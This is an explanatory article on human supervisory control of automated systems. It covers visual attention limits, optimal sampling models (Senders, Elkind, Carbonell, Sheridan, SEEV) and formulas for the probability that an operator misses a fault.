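# Limited attention and missed faults in supervisory control

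## Supervisory control and the limits of attention

Supervisory control means setting goals for an automated system, watching it, and stepping in when necessary. Pilots do this with autopilots, and control-room staff do it with power stations and chemical plants. The person usually can't watch everything at once. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have long investigated how people divide their attention and what they miss as a result.

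A simulated flight task shows how an operator can miss a fault. The operator uses a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a small rectangle in the middle of a computer screen, which stands in for flying the aircraft by hand. To the left are four engine gauges, each a vertical scale with a pointer that wavers around the midpoint. When a pointer settles too high or too low, an automatic system normally corrects it without the operator's help. This time, the third pointer shifts upward and the system fails to correct it. The pointer wavers around its new position while the operator follows the target toward the edge of the rectangle. Ten seconds later, the pointer moves back to the middle. The operator then glances at the gauges, sees four normal readings, and returns to the target.

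The layout comes from software that NASA built to imitate the work of an aircrew while staying simple enough for non-pilots, described by Comstock and Arnegard (1992) in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. The fault is designed to vanish if nobody responds, with the pointer returning to normal after an interval that the experimenter sets. The full battery also has two warning lights, a set of fuel tanks to keep level, and radio messages over headphones. More than thirty years later, the US Army has its own version, which Vogl, McCurry and colleagues present as a platform for studying automation in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. The automatic gauge monitor follows Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who used a flight simulation to study how well people catch automation failures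 while they have other work to do.

### From acting to watching

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave an early account of supervisory control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, with particular attention to a person supervising a system that can do part of the work by itself. Five years later, Sheridan chaired a workshop that produced a general definition. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) applies the term "supervisory control" to everything a person does to deal with a complex, partly automatic process through a computer.

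Supervisory control is named by analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must also close a control loop, meaning it senses the state of the process, acts on it, senses the result and acts again without waiting for the person. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing.

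The supervisor's work can be divided into a repeating cycle. The supervisor plans what the automation should do, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome to plan better. Intervention depends on monitoring because the supervisor must know about a fault before intervening.

Someone who controls a process by hand has to look at the readings to know what to do next. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of the control task, but may be poor at noticing changes in the others. Automating the control task removes that reason to look. In the simulation, the joystick task requires the operator to keep looking at the target, but no task requires them to look at the gauges, because the automatic system now does the work that would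 have required it.

Bainbridge was also sceptical of how these jobs arise. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who typically has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She found it ironic that the automatic controller is there because it does the job better than the person, who then has to check that it is doing the job properly.

Supervisory control also increases the number of things one person has to watch. One supervisor with one computer can oversee many low-level control systems, and Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once. An operator who used to run one pump by hand may end up responsible for twenty.

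### Why looks come one at a time

The simulation shows all the gauges on one screen. The operator can see the whole screen at once, but not clearly enough to read every gauge, so monitoring them is harder than it seems.

Sharp colour vision covers only the few degrees around the point where the eye is aimed, roughly the width of a thumb or two at arm's length. The cells responsible for it are densely packed in the fovea, the central part of the retina, and become much sparser toward the edge. *Eye tracking in the cockpit* (Glaholt, 2014), a review of six decades of work on pilots' eye movements, explains that a pilot has to point the fovea straight at an instrument to read it. People therefore read the instruments on a panel one at a time, and each eye movement determines what they read next.

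A pilot looks from one instrument to another with a saccade, a fast jump of the eyes. A pilot who has been watching distant traffic must also turn both eyes inward to look at the near panel. The brain suppresses vision during a saccade, so the pilot takes in visual information only during fixations, when the eyes rest. Glaholt puts the average fixation at 200 to 400 milliseconds depending on the task, although single fixations run from about 40 milliseconds to more than 800. Those figures come from reading, viewing scenes and visual search. Pilots would presumably look longer at an instrument that is hard to read.

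One fixation may not be enough to read a gauge. Harris, in *Effects of Foveal Information Processing*, summarised seven years of NASA recordings of how long pilots look at one instrument before looking away. The distribution typically peaks at about half a second and has a long tail that reaches about two and a half seconds. For looks that involve no control movement, the distribution tends to have two peaks, and Harris thought that these looks mixed two activities. In a "glance" the pilot picks up only the direction of a needle, as one might read the hour hand of a clock from across a room. In a "read" the pilot gets the actual value and perhaps how fast it is changing. The durations overlap, so a look of middling length could be either.

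The pilots in these recordings spent as much as three quarters of their time on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking. At that rate, they had fifteen seconds of each minute left for everything else. That is enough for about thirty half-second looks, which a crowded panel soon uses up. Harris reports that when pilots had to make a conscious decision, their scanning broke down and they tended to stare, usually at the attitude indicator. Some of the less experienced pilots stared for ten to fifteen seconds, longer than the fault lasted in the simulated flight above.

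Peripheral vision provides little detail or colour, but it is good at detecting motion and supplies the information the visual system uses to pick where to look next. High contrast attracts the eyes, and so do the person's own goals. People can also shift their attention to one side without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention, and they detect things faster on the side where they expect them. In ordinary viewing, though, gaze and attention move closely together, so Glaholt treats eye position as a good guide to what a pilot is processing. Pilots' own accounts are less reliable. Some insist that they never look at the altimeter and pick up their height from the corner of the eye, but Harris believed that these pilots do glance briefly at the instrument without knowing it.

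How much peripheral vision helps also depends on the fault. The red warning light in the NASA battery comes on where there was no light before, so an operator might well notice it without looking directly at it. Gauge faults are harder to notice this way because the pointers waver all the time, so movement alone doesn't indicate a fault. A faulty gauge's pointer wavers around a slightly wrong position, and an operator probably has to look directly at the gauge to see that.

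An operator whose eyes are on the target can still hear the radio, and a sound can signal a fault on a gauge that nobody is looking at. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms with sound signals for any rare fault that a person must notice quickly. She also asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working, a question with no very reassuring answer. Listening also takes attention. In the simulation, the operator has to pick out the callsign NGT504 from similar ones, then look at the radio panel to change the frequency. One of the tasks that NASA researchers used to increase pilots' mental workload consisted of spoken digits, which made no demand on the eyes.

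### Channels, looks and fault windows

A channel is a source of information that the operator must look at separately, whatever the hardware. In the simulated flight, each gauge is a channel, and so is the drifting target. A single screen can hold dozens of channels, and a designer who merges four readings into one easily read shape may turn four channels into one. The term also applies to other kinds of supervision, where a camera feed or an AI agent's log is a channel.

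A look, or sample, is one act of attending to one channel. A channel is unmonitored whenever nobody is attending to it. The term does not imply negligence, since even a diligent operator leaves three of four gauges unmonitored while checking the other one, and all four while flying the aircraft.

The fault window is the time during which a person can see a fault and still correct it. The experimenter chooses its length in the simulation (ten seconds in the case above), while in a real plant it depends on how the process behaves. Bainbridge contrasted failures that finish within a few seconds with slower ones that leave an operator several minutes to work out what is happening. The window may also open some time after the fault begins. She warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.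 In that case there may be no window at all, however closely the operator watches.

A miss is a fault that the person does not detect within its fault window.

### Three ways to miss a fault

The operator in the simulated flight was looking elsewhere for the whole ten seconds. Small changes to the scenario lead to the same bad outcome through a different sequence of events.

Suppose the operator did look at the third gauge five seconds into the fault, when the fault was visible, but noticed nothing wrong. Bainbridge gave an industrial example of this. A classic way to make operators attend to a steady process is to have them keep a written log of its readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A hurried glance might have a similar result if it was long enough to show which way a needle pointed but too short to show exactly where.

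Suppose an operator watching a battery of gauges, each with its own key, sees that the third pointer is too high but presses the key for the second gauge. In a real plant, the equivalent is more likely to be a wrong diagnosis or a clumsy correction. Bainbridge argued that automation increases the risk of both, because manual skills decay without use and a person who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date understanding of the plant. She noted that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system gets no such period. An operator who detects a fault but responds wrongly has not strictly missed it, but the case looks like a miss from outside because the right response never came.

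These differences affect which remedy would work. More frequent looks at the gauges would probably have let the operator whose eyes stayed on the target catch the fault, but they would do less for the one who looked and noticed nothing. The one who pressed the wrong key needs practice or a better keyboard. Investigators cannot tell the first two apart from a record of only faults and key presses, so they also need to know where each operator looked.

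Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that after airline accidents the pilots' monitoring has usually been described as "inadequate," "ineffective," or "insufficient," and that regulators have called for better monitoring even though scientific knowledge of it is scarce. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that incident analyses blame human error without properly asking whether the demands on the person's attention were realistic. Their main concern is attention that fades over a long watch, but their argument also applies to a fresh, fully alert operator, who still reads only one gauge at a time.

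The operator in the simulation had to fly the aircraft, and they could not do that without looking at the target. They may have neglected the gauges, or they may have divided their looks as well as anyone could have and the fault happened to fall in a gap. The miss alone does not show which happened. Calling the operator complacent, meaning roughly that they trusted the automation too much to check it, requires some idea of how often they should have checked, and that depends on what the other channels required at the same time.

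The psychologist Neville Moray argued that missing a fault does not by itself show that a person monitored poorly, and that a fair judgement has to start from how often the person should have checked each channel.

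## Optimal sampling of several channels

How often a person should check a gauge depends on why they are checking it. Keeping a continuous record of a temperature takes many readings, but a person who only has to shut a valve when the temperature gets too high can usually manage with fewer. The earliest calculations of an ideal looking rate treated monitoring as record-keeping and used an existing result from communication engineering.

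### Sampling by bandwidth

The signal shown by a wavering pointer is a mixture of slow and fast sine waves. Its bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest wave, in cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon set out for communication channels, 2W evenly spaced samples a second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal.

Take a pointer that swings up and down once every ten seconds, so that W is 0.1. An operator who looks every ten seconds catches it at the same point of its swing each time, and can't tell that it moves at all. Looking every five seconds gives two readings per swing, which is the 2W rate. (For a perfectly regular swing the operator should look slightly more often, in case every look lands just as the pointer passes the middle.)

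John Senders, who studied attention at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed in the 1950s that an ideal observer would look at each instrument 2W times a second. If each look takes s seconds, including the time to move the eyes there, a channel takes up 2W × s of every second. Looks come one at a time, so these shares add up, and the observer can keep up with n channels only if

2W₁s₁ + 2W₂s₂ + … + 2Wₙsₙ ≤ 1.

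*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report to NASA, puts the average look at an aircraft-type instrument at about 0.40 seconds. The table applies that figure to four dials from Senders's first experiment.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Seconds between looks | Share of the observer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
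| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 6.4% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 3.13 | 12.8% |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 25.6% |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 51.2% |
| All four | 2.40 | | 96.0% |

The operator has just enough time to sample all four dials. If each look took half a second, the most common duration in Harris's recordings of pilots, sampling them would take 120 per cent of the available time.

A total looking time below 100 per cent does not guarantee a workable schedule. The fastest dial needs a look every 0.78 seconds, and each look takes 0.40 seconds. If those looks were evenly spaced, the gaps between them would last 0.38 seconds, too short for a look at any other dial. Senders and colleagues accepted that the intervals would be irregular except in special cases, such as when all the instruments moved alike.

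The time per look also depends on how exactly the person has to read the dial. Senders and colleagues assumed that a look takes a fixed time C, for moving and settling the eyes, plus a time that grows with the information in the reading:

s = K log₂(A/E) + C.

Here A is the typical size of the pointer's movement, E is the permitted error, and K is the number of seconds needed to take in one bit of information. Halving E adds one bit to every look. Senders and colleagues thought 0.2 seconds per bit was reasonable, so halving E would lengthen a 0.40-second look to 0.60 seconds, and the four dials would then take up 144 per cent of the observer's time. On this theory, nobody should look more often than 2W, because extra looks add nothing to the total information and each one takes another fixed time C.

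### What people did with four dials and six

Senders ran the four-dial experiment in the mid-1950s and published it in full in 1964. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how five undergraduates watched the dials for an hour a day over thirty days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. A camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. The average looking rate rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), following 0.05 + 2.44W looks per second. The theory predicts 2W, so the result was good for such a simple idea, although a straight line is easy to fit to four points.

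The NASA report describes a second attempt with six dials, whose bandwidths again totalled 1.20 cycles per second. Five high-school students sat facing two rows of three electrical meters, and each pressed a silent switch when any needle went beyond 40 in either direction on a scale that ran to 50. They practised for about ten hours before Senders and colleagues filmed them. The experimenters told them that their pay would include a bonus for accuracy, but assigned the bonuses at random.

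On the film, two consecutive looks at the same dial appeared as one long look. Senders and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that each look goes to a dial at random, with probability proportional to the dial's bandwidth. The fastest dial would then receive 40 per cent of all looks, and 40 per cent of those would follow a look at the same dial and go uncounted. The averages below come from only three of the five students, because a camera fault spoiled the timing for one and the fastest dial failed while another was watching.

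| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per second in theory | Looks per second on film | Looks per second after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.494 | 0.823 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.435 | 0.596 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.425 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.284 | 0.316 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.236 | 0.246 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.215 | 0.221 |

The students looked more often at faster dials, but the differences were much smaller than they should have been. After the correction, the looking rate rose by 1.34 for each unit of bandwidth instead of 2. The students needed to look at the slowest dial about every seventeen seconds but looked at it every four or five. The corrected rates add up to 2.6 looks a second, slightly more than the 2.4 that the theory requires, so the students looked often enough overall but spread their looks too evenly across the dials.

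Senders and colleagues suggested that the students forgot what the slow dials had last shown and looked at them again to remember. They also suspected that their signals, built from sums of sine waves, were so predictable that a student could safely leave a fast dial for longer. The students' behaviour changed in a further experiment with a random signal generator, which Senders and colleagues took as strong support for the predictability explanation. Velocity may also matter, because a look that reveals a pointer's velocity as well as its position halves the number of looks needed for reconstruction, from 2W to W.

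The student knew the dead dial as one to watch, and she looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third. By the tenth minute she had stopped. Most of the spare looks went to the other five dials in roughly equal shares. She had evidently expected the dial to move and took several minutes to give up on it. This is sensible if a person has to learn a channel's bandwidth, but it also shows how someone might stop checking a gauge that stays still for a long time.

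The sum over channels also assumes that the channels are independent. Senders and colleagues tested this by mixing one dial's signal into another's until their correlation was 0.9, so observers could infer much about one dial from the other. The students gave the pair only about 7 per cent less time than two unrelated dials would have required. Only one of the five noticed the connection on first seeing the dials. Senders and colleagues expected pilots to make better use of such connections, because pilots know which instruments move together and why.

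### The replication

Eisma and colleagues were the first to repeat the six-dial study directly. They tested 86 university students, using an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second, compared with 12 film frames a second in the original. The students watched seven 90-second videos, each showing six dials with the original bandwidths, and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed a dashed line.

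The looking rates came out almost the same. In Senders's pooled results the filmed rate was about 0.18 + 0.61W, and in the replication the slope was again about 0.6, with a starting value of about 0.2. The slope looks dismal beside the theoretical 2, but that comparison is a little unfair. Both studies counted repeat looks at one dial as a single look. If the theoretical rates lose their hidden repeats in the same way, the slope to expect is about 1.2, and people managed roughly half of it. (The old four-dial slope of 2.44 probably already included a correction for repeats, because it puts slightly more than half of all looks on the fastest dial, which a raw count cannot do.)

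Students in the study by Eisma and colleagues detected only 48 per cent of crossings in their first video and 51 per cent in their last. A crossing counted as detected if the student pressed the bar within half a second before or after it.

The similarity between the two sets of results is also puzzling. Senders thought that people needed long practice to learn the bandwidths of the dials, yet the students in the replication had twenty seconds with a single dial and behaved like his trained observers from the start. The slope rose only slightly with experience, from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last. Either people learn bandwidths very quickly or they rely on something else.

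### Deciding when to look again

The students' task was what Senders and colleagues call check-reading. They only had to know whether each value was too high, too low or acceptable and, as the NASA report acknowledges, were not asked to reconstruct a signal. All the pointers in the four-dial experiment had the same typical swing and the same limits, so a dial that moved twice as fast approached its limits twice as often. Looking at dials in proportion to their bandwidth was therefore the right policy for check-reading too, and the straight line does not particularly support the idea that people monitor in order to reconstruct signals.

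A person who is check-reading can use the last reading to decide when to come back. A pointer near its limit needs another look soon, while one in the middle can wait. Jerome Elkind worked this out for the NASA report. Let Y be the last reading, measured from the pointer's average position, and L the limit. Let σ be the pointer's standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely it wanders. Let ρ(τ) be the correlation between readings τ seconds apart, which starts at 1 and falls toward 0. After τ seconds, the best guess for the pointer is ρ(τ)Y, and the uncertainty around that guess has grown to σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²). The observer should look again when

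ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L,

where n reflects how much risk the observer accepts. A tolerated chance of 1 per cent that the pointer is over the limit corresponds to an n of about 2.33.

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the correlation falls off as e^(−τ/10), with τ in seconds. The next look is due in 6.7 seconds if the last reading was exactly average, but in 1.3 seconds if it was halfway between the average and the limit. No fixed looking rate is correct for this gauge, because the right interval depends on the last reading.

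Elkind's rule controls the chance that the pointer is over the limit when the observer looks back. The pointer could still exceed the limit and return between looks. The rule also doesn't account for the other channels or for the observer's ability to see which way the pointer is moving.

Senders could not test this kind of rule in the 1960s because his film recorded the eyes but not the positions of the pointers. Eisma and colleagues recorded both in the eye-tracking study and found that a student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, even if it was moving away from the threshold. When a normally slow dial happened to move fast, they looked at it about as much as they looked at the fast dials.

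These results count against strictly regular sampling. They are weaker support for Elkind's calculation, because it relies on memory of the last reading and the students could have been reacting to movement at the edge of their vision instead. In a pilot test with larger dials and red threshold marks, Eisma and colleagues found that one participant could do the task adequately while staring at the centre of the screen.

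### Carbonell's queue

Elkind's rule specifies when an observer should look at one gauge, but two gauges can fall due at the same moment, and then one has to wait. Senders and colleagues suggested treating this as a queueing problem. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, turned the idea into a rule for choosing which gauge to look at next. He described a pilot's instruments as competing for attention, and measured the urgency of each by the risk of not looking at it.

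The risk for an instrument is the probability P that its pointer will pass a limit, multiplied by the loss c if that happens. P grows with the time since the pilot last looked at the instrument. While the pilot reads one instrument, the total risk is the sum of c × P over all the others. Reading an instrument removes its term from the sum, so the pilot keeps the total risk as low as possible by next reading the instrument with the largest c × P.

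Suppose a missed altitude limit carries a penalty of 100 units and has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, which gives a risk of 2. A missed engine temperature limit carries a penalty of 20 and has a 5 per cent chance, which gives a risk of 1. The pilot looks at the altimeter first, although the temperature limit is more likely to be missed. The altimeter's risk then drops to nearly zero and starts to build again, so the pilot looks at the temperature gauge next. No instrument has a fixed looking rate under this rule, and the penalties can change with the phase of flight.

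Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, compared the model with the eye movements of people flying missions in a Link trainer, an early flight simulator. The simulated looks correlated well with the real ones. But before the model can simulate any looks, someone has to decide how serious it would be to miss each limit, such as an altitude limit, and this can't be measured directly. With well-chosen values, the model may match a pilot's scanning without showing that the pilot weighs risks in this way.

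Carbonell's rule is also limited to planning one step ahead. If one gauge has a steady risk of 5 and another has a risk of 4 that will double within half a second, a pilot following the rule checks the steady gauge first, although it would be better to check the other before its risk doubles.

### When looking has a price

In Carbonell's model, the only drawback of looking at one instrument is that it delays the pilot's looks at the others. Looking can also take effort or interrupt work that the person would rather continue. Thomas Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) addresses these drawbacks. His supervisor uses each reading to choose a control setting, which fits the situation less and less well as the reading ages. The best interval between looks gives the highest average benefit per second after subtracting a penalty for each look.

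A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a look costs c, and that t seconds after a look the supervisor is losing kt per second by acting on old information. With a look every T seconds, the average cost per second is

c/T + kT/2.

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second, and their total is smallest when T = √(2c/k). If each look carries a penalty of 1 unit and k is 0.02, the supervisor should look every ten seconds. If losses build up four times as fast, the interval falls only to five seconds, because each additional look adds its own penalty. Under the sampling theorem, by contrast, a gauge that moves four times as fast needs four times as many looks, whatever the penalty for looking.

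This approach is difficult to apply because it requires estimating the loss from looking at a channel and the loss from relying on stale information in the same units. For a busy operator, the loss from looking at one channel comes mostly from not watching the others, and it changes from moment to moment. Eisma and colleagues noted that no one had tested Sheridan's model with eye-tracking equipment.

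### SEEV

The most widely used successor to these models is largely a description of where people look, although part of it can serve as a standard. Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced it in 2003 under the name SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual form, the tendency to look at an area is a weighted sum:

salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a separate weight on each term. Salience is how much something stands out from its background. Effort is the eye or head movement needed to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, for which bandwidth is the usual measure. Value is the importance of noticing it.

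Expectancy and value do much the same job as Carbonell's probability and cost. An ideal observer would be guided mainly by those two. Salience and effort help to explain why a real observer strays, for instance by watching a flashing light that doesn't matter or neglecting an important gauge at the far end of the panel. (Effort can belong in an optimum too, since longer eye movements take time.)

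Eisma and colleagues report that many experiments support SEEV, and their own data support parts of it. They arranged the dials differently in each video. When the fast dials were in the middle, the looking rate rose by 1.00 for each unit of bandwidth. It rose by only 0.44 when the fast dials were in the corners, the layout that required the most eye movement. Between those two layouts, the students' looks at the fastest dial fell from 0.55 to 0.43 per second, while looks at the slowest dial roughly doubled. The trend across the seven layouts was uneven, though, and the fifth layout had the shallowest slope.

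This fit is qualitative. Eisma and colleagues did not estimate the weights in SEEV or compare it with a queueing model, and their dials all had equal value, so they could not test the value term. Fleetwood varied value in a dissertation. In three experiments with five people each, how long people looked at a dial each time depended on the points they could earn there and on a delay before the dial became visible.

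The formula's terms are hard to separate in practice, because a dial with a high bandwidth has a fast pointer, which makes it more salient as well as more likely to cross a limit. The same problem affects older data. When Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded forty pilots landing aircraft, they took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved most, but no one could check this because Fitts had not recorded the readings.

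### Reconstruction or expected loss

In Senders's theory, the ideal observer tries to know the value of every signal at every moment, and all errors of a given size are equally bad. In the later theories of Carbonell and Sheridan, the observer tries to lose as little as possible, so an error matters only if it leads to a worse outcome. These two aims can require quite different looking rates.

Two gauges that fluctuate in exactly the same way but have different limits need the same number of looks for reconstruction. Under Elkind's rule, with a tolerated risk of 1 per cent, a gauge whose limit is two standard deviations from the average needs another look 6.7 seconds after an average reading. A gauge whose limit is two and a half standard deviations away does not need another look after such a reading, because its chance of being over the limit never reaches 1 per cent. If passing that limit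 would be disastrous, the observer should accept a much smaller risk, and the gauge would then need another look.

The pointer of an oil pressure gauge hardly moves in normal running. Its bandwidth might be 0.005 cycles per second, for which the 2W rule requires a look every hundred seconds. But bandwidth describes only normal variation, not a failure such as a burst pipe. If the pressure can collapse at any time and the engine will be ruined twenty seconds later, a look every hundred seconds will usually come too late. The 2W rule doesn't take this twenty-second fault window into account. An operator who checks the gauge once a minute is looking more often than reconstruction requires, but probably not often enough to save the engine.

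## The probability of a missed fault

An operator who checks the oil pressure gauge once a minute can save the engine from a burst oil pipe only if the next look comes within twenty seconds of the burst. The pipe is equally likely to burst at any point in the minute between two looks. If it bursts in the last twenty seconds, the next look comes in time, but if it bursts in the first forty, the engine fails before the operator looks again. The operator therefore misses two in three of these faults on average, however carefully they read the gauge.

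### Evenly spaced looks

The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Suppose the operator looks at a channel λ times a second at equal intervals, which leaves 1/λ seconds between looks. A fault starts at a random moment and stays visible for T seconds. The wait until the next look is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1/λ seconds, and the operator catches the fault if the wait is no longer than T. That happens in a share λT of cases, so

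P(miss) = 1 − λT when λT is below 1, and P(miss) = 0 otherwise.

The product λT is the average number of looks in a fault window. Every window contains at least one look when λT is one or more, but only some windows contain a look when it is below one. The formula applies when an operator who looks at a channel during a fault always notices the fault.

Evenly spaced looks can catch more faults than unevenly spaced looks at the same average rate. With a ten-second window, one look every ten seconds catches every fault. Suppose an operator instead alternates between gaps of five and fifteen seconds, which still averages one look every ten seconds. A fault that starts in the first five seconds of a fifteen-second gap will be over before the next look. Those five seconds make up a quarter of each twenty-second cycle, so the operator misses 25 per cent of faults. The average looking rate is therefore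 not enough to show that a schedule is safe, because the misses come from the long gaps.

Fault windows can vary in length too. *Robot Monitoring for the Detection and Confirmation of Stochastic Events* (2014) describes a robot that visits several places in a fixed cycle, looking for events that last a random time. Their durations follow an exponential distribution, so many events are much shorter than average. If gauge faults behaved like this and the operator looked at even intervals, once per average window, 37 per cent of faults would still end before the operator saw them. To confirm that an event has lasted long enough to count, the robot must also find it still going on at a later visit. Similarly, an operator who needs two looks to be sure that a pointer has shifted needs at least two evenly spaced looks per window to catch every fault.

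### Randomly timed looks

A person with other work to do rarely looks at a gauge at equal intervals. At the opposite extreme from a regular schedule, a look is equally likely to come at any moment, regardless of when the last one came. Let q be the probability that a look at a faulty channel leads the operator to notice the fault. To find the chance of a miss, divide the fault window into n very short slices. The chance that the operator looks and notices within any one slice is qλT/n, so the chance of getting through all n slices without noticing is (1 − qλT/n)ⁿ. As the slices become shorter, this approaches

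P(miss) = exp(−qλT).

Here exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Each additional successful look expected per window cuts the miss probability to about 37 per cent of its previous value. The probability never reaches zero, because randomly timed looks sometimes leave a long gap.

*Search Theory* (Morse, 1974) makes the same kind of comparison for searches over an area. In one case, a searcher who sweeps the whole area without covering any ground twice is certain to find the target. A searcher who looks over the same total area in randomly placed glances has only a 63 per cent chance, because some glances fall on ground already searched. Searches with some regularity give results in between.

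Morse thought that people hunting for a book on disordered shelves follow the random search formula quite closely, at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 a minute, a search of 300 books has a 63 per cent chance of success after two minutes, and doubling the time to four minutes raises the chance only to 86 per cent.

The table below gives the probability of a miss for both kinds of schedule, when a look always reveals a visible fault and when it does so four times in five.

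| Looks per fault window (λT) | Evenly spaced, q = 1 | Evenly spaced, q = 0.8 | Randomly timed, q = 1 | Randomly timed, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 61% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 37% | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

The columns for imperfect looks are calculated as if each look were an independent chance to notice the fault. If whatever hid the fault on the first look also hides it on the second, extra looks reduce the chance of a miss by less than the table shows.

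Most operators probably fall between the two schedules. Morse advised searchers to follow parallel, equally spaced paths whenever they could, but warned that anyone who plans on such paths and then strays from them will overestimate the chance of success. A designer who assumes evenly spaced looks risks the same error. With one look per window, the estimated miss rate could be from zero to 37 per cent, even if every look is perfect.

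### The attention budget

The looks at n channels have to fit into the operator's time, as they did for Senders's ideal observer. With any looking rate λ in place of 2W, and s still the seconds per look, the limit is

λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λₙsₙ ≤ 1.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, applied such a budget to the NASA flight task, in which a gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds. They took half a second as the shortest realistic look for an experienced operator and assumed one second for their participants, who had never used the simulation.

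Suppose an operator checks identical gauges in rotation, spends one second on each, and always notices a fault when looking at the faulty gauge. The fault window is ten seconds. With ten gauges, the operator looks at each one every ten seconds, so λT is 1 and no faults are missed. With twenty gauges, the operator looks at each one every twenty seconds, so λT falls to 0.5 and half of all faults are missed. With ten gauges, the operator also misses half of all faults if a manual task, such as keeping the aircraft on course, takes half the operator's time.

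More generally, an operator who can spend a fraction a of their time on n gauges will miss a fraction 1 − aT/(ns) of the faults, or none if that value is negative. One person can watch at most aT/s gauges without missing a fault. Half-second looks would double this limit if the operator could still recognise a fault that quickly.

When the windows differ, a channel with window T needs a look at least every T seconds, so it takes up s/T of the operator's time. If those shares add up to more than 1, some faults will go unseen whatever the operator does. A total of 1 or less does not guarantee that every fault will be seen. Suppose gauge A needs a look every two seconds, gauge B every three, and gauge C every hundred. With one-second looks, the three take up 84 per cent of the time, but no schedule meets all three needs. The operator has to look at A in the seconds just before and just after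 any look at C, because A can't go two seconds without a look. B then goes three seconds without one.

Mathematicians call this puzzle pinwheel scheduling. Kawamura (2026), in *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling*, proved that a workable schedule always exists if the shares add up to no more than 5/6 (about 83 per cent), as Chan and Chin conjectured in 1993. The proof applies to windows that are a whole number of looks long, and other windows can safely be rounded down. The example with A, B and C shows that no higher limit would work for every set of windows. If the windows have at most two different lengths, though, a schedule exists whenever the shares add up to no more than 100 per cent.

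Between those limits, whether a schedule exists depends on the particular windows. Four gauges, A to D, with windows of 3, 4, 5 and 8 seconds take up 91 per cent of the time, and the operator can cover them by repeating the order A, B, C, A, D, B, A, C. If D's window is cut to 7 seconds, the total rises only to 93 per cent, but no order works. Kawamura's result also concerns only whether a schedule exists, and a person might struggle to find or follow one. For some sets of channels, every schedule takes an extremely long time to repeat.

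### Why the best plan may neglect a channel

The operator with twenty gauges could rotate through all of them and miss half the faults on each, or watch ten perfectly and ignore the rest. If faults are equally common on every gauge, the operator misses the same number either way. If faults are more common on some gauges, the operator misses fewer by watching those and ignoring the others.

The following figures are invented to show how this works. Channel A has 90 per cent of the faults and channel B has 10 per cent. Every miss costs the same, every look is perfect, and the two channels have equally long fault windows. The operator has time for one evenly spaced look per window. If a share x of the looks goes to A and the rest to B, the proportion of all faults missed is

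0.9(1 − x) + 0.1x = 0.9 − 0.8x.

The total number of missed faults falls steadily as x rises, so the best plan gives every look to A. The operator then misses only the faults on B, which are 10 per cent of all faults. An even split misses 50 per cent. With two evenly spaced looks per window, the operator could give one to each channel and miss no faults.

Randomly timed looks bring diminishing returns, which gives B more of a chance. If A receives a looks per window on average and B receives b, the proportion missed is

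0.9 exp(−a) + 0.1 exp(−b).

With two looks per window in total, the best plan still ignores B and misses 22 per cent of faults, compared with 37 per cent for an even split. Looking at B becomes worthwhile only once A gets about 2.2 looks per window, because until then another look at A gains more than a first look at B.

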